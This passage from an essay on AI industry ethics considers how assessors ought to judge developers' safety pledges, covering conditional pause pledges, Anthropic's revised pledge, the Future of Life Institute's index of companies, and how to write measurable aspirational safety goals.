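University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes how Schaefer and Jeffers used game theory to model how people send true and false moral signals. They argue that blaming hypocrites helps keep moral communication reliable, and they think knowing this purpose can help people tell when someone is misusing accusations of hypocrisy for political ends. For example, a critic who wants AI companies' promises to be reliable should apply the same test to every company,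 while a competitor may only want to embarrass its rival.

It would be strange if a company could avoid all its duties by saying nothing. Suppose two developers each release an untested model that helps criminals break into hospitals. One had promised to test its models and the other had promised nothing. Both have done the same harm to the hospitals, and the second developer is not excused because it made no promise. The first has also wronged the people who relied on its word.

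Advertising a commitment creates a duty to be truthful, to keep the promise and to answer questions about it, but the duty to protect people from a dangerous product comes from the danger. Biddle and colleagues' view is convincing about the duties that advertising creates, and they don't claim that it covers the duty to protect people. An assessor can still use the ideal standard to criticise the conduct of a company that advertises no commitments.

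Very few AI companies are completely silent about ethics and safety. A developer that sells a model to hospitals implies that the model is fit for hospital use, even if its website never mentions ethics. Hospitals can fairly ask what evidence supports that implied claim.

### Pause pledges that depend on competitors

A developer that fears losing its lead to careless competitors is more candid if it makes its pause pledge conditional from the start than if it makes an absolute promise it expects to break. Huppert and colleagues' findings suggest that the public may still trust the developer less for making the conditional pledge.

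A conditional promise can also be almost worthless, depending on the condition. Suppose a developer promises to pause only if all its competitors have strong safeguards. One competitor without them would release the developer and any other company that made the same promise. If each competitor has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that the developer's promise applies is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, with four competitors and 11 per cent with ten.

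Promises to pause if others pause have another weakness. If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, they can keep their word either by pausing together or by never pausing. For a pause to happen, one company has to go first or an outside body has to set a date for both. A better promise would be to pause on a named date if specified competitors have publicly agreed to do the same and to let an assessor check that they have.

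Judgments of Anthropic's change to its pause pledge depend on the standard used. Version 3.0 is a retreat from the earlier pledge, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse it to restore the credibility of its commitments. Under the new pledge, Anthropic may have no breach to account for until the conditions are met. The company still does well compared with its peers, since the institute ranks it first overall.

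Anthropic's defenders could reasonably object if critics punished the company for weakening a pledge while ignoring developers that never made one, because that would teach others not to make pledges. The institute criticises the retreat but also grades all nine companies against the same standards, which treats Anthropic fairly without excusing it.

Conditional pledges don't need a gentler standard. If the condition is met, the company should keep its promise in full. Until then, an assessor can estimate how often the condition is likely to be met and give the company little credit if it would hardly ever be met. To judge whether the company let down employees and customers, the assessor should use the version of the pledge that applied when they made their decisions.

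### Companies without a published framework

Companies much like the imaginary company C appear in the Future of Life Institute's index. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published safety framework when the institute collected its evidence but avoided a failing grade, while xAI had published one and failed. The reviewers considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because they found no procedure linking a breach to the company's release decisions.

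If companies were judged only by their own commitments, an assessor could check whether xAI followed its framework but would have no framework to check at Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The institute's absolute standards put both of them ahead of xAI. This is a reason to doubt that publishing a framework is an achievement in itself, but it doesn't show that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had better intentions. The institute attributes their ratings largely to the regulatory environment in China.

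A customer who wants to know how safe a model is has little reason to care whether the developer tested it because of a law or a promise. The difference matters more if the law has gaps. If a new danger appeared, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could wait for the government to act, which the reviewers call "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI. With a framework that went beyond the law, outsiders would at least know what the companies planned to do in the meantime.

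Mistral, a French developer that also failed and had no published framework, objects to the criteria themselves. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, as it does. Mistral says its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

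Part of this objection is fair. Mistral can't monitor a model that runs on a customer's own computers, so an assessor shouldn't expect it to detect misuse there as OpenAI might on its own service. Outsiders can also test an open model without the company's permission, so they rely less on its claims. But only Mistral can test the model before releasing it, and it can't recall the weights afterwards. An open developer therefore needs different criteria for monitoring, and arguably stricter ones for testing before release.

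### What a separate standard would have to require

A separate standard makes most sense for open-ended commitments, because a company that hasn't promised a particular act can't break its word by failing to do it. The standard would still have to be strict enough to exclude empty talk. An acceptable aspiration might read: "Outside teams tested three of our ten releases this year. We aim for six in ten next year and all of them by the end of 2028. We will publish the figure every January."

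The statement begins by admitting that the company currently falls well short of its goal, so a hospital that buys one of the untested models knows to arrange its own tests. The company also keeps the full standard as its goal and doesn't suggest that testing three models in ten is good enough. Jordan's honest hypocrites did something similar.

The company also has to show whether it is improving. If outside teams test five models in ten next year, up from three this year, the company has missed its interim target but made progress. It should keep the same definition of a test throughout, or it could reach the target by replacing a two-week examination with an afternoon's work.

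Companies can weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military applications of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. There may be good arguments for military work, but a company that has dropped a restriction can't present its new position as an early step towards the old one.

A deadline prevents the company from staying at an early stage forever. The company could postpone it once for a reason outsiders can check, such as the closure of a testing laboratory. If it keeps postponing, an assessor should conclude that it has abandoned the goal. A promise to publish the figure every January is also a definite commitment that the company can break, even though the goal itself is only an aspiration.

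The White House item on supporting AI that helps with climate change and cancer would not pass, because it has no starting point, measure or date. Anthropic's public safety goals come closer, but would be more convincing if someone outside the company graded its progress.

Companies may be reluctant to admit such gaps voluntarily, especially if the public prefers bold promises. Large customers or regulators could reduce this problem by asking every developer for the same figures, so that a candid company isn't the only one reporting an embarrassing number. They should also not accept the aspiration as a substitute for a law, because a company that truly expects outside teams to test all its models by the end of 2028 has little reason to oppose a law that requires it from 2029.
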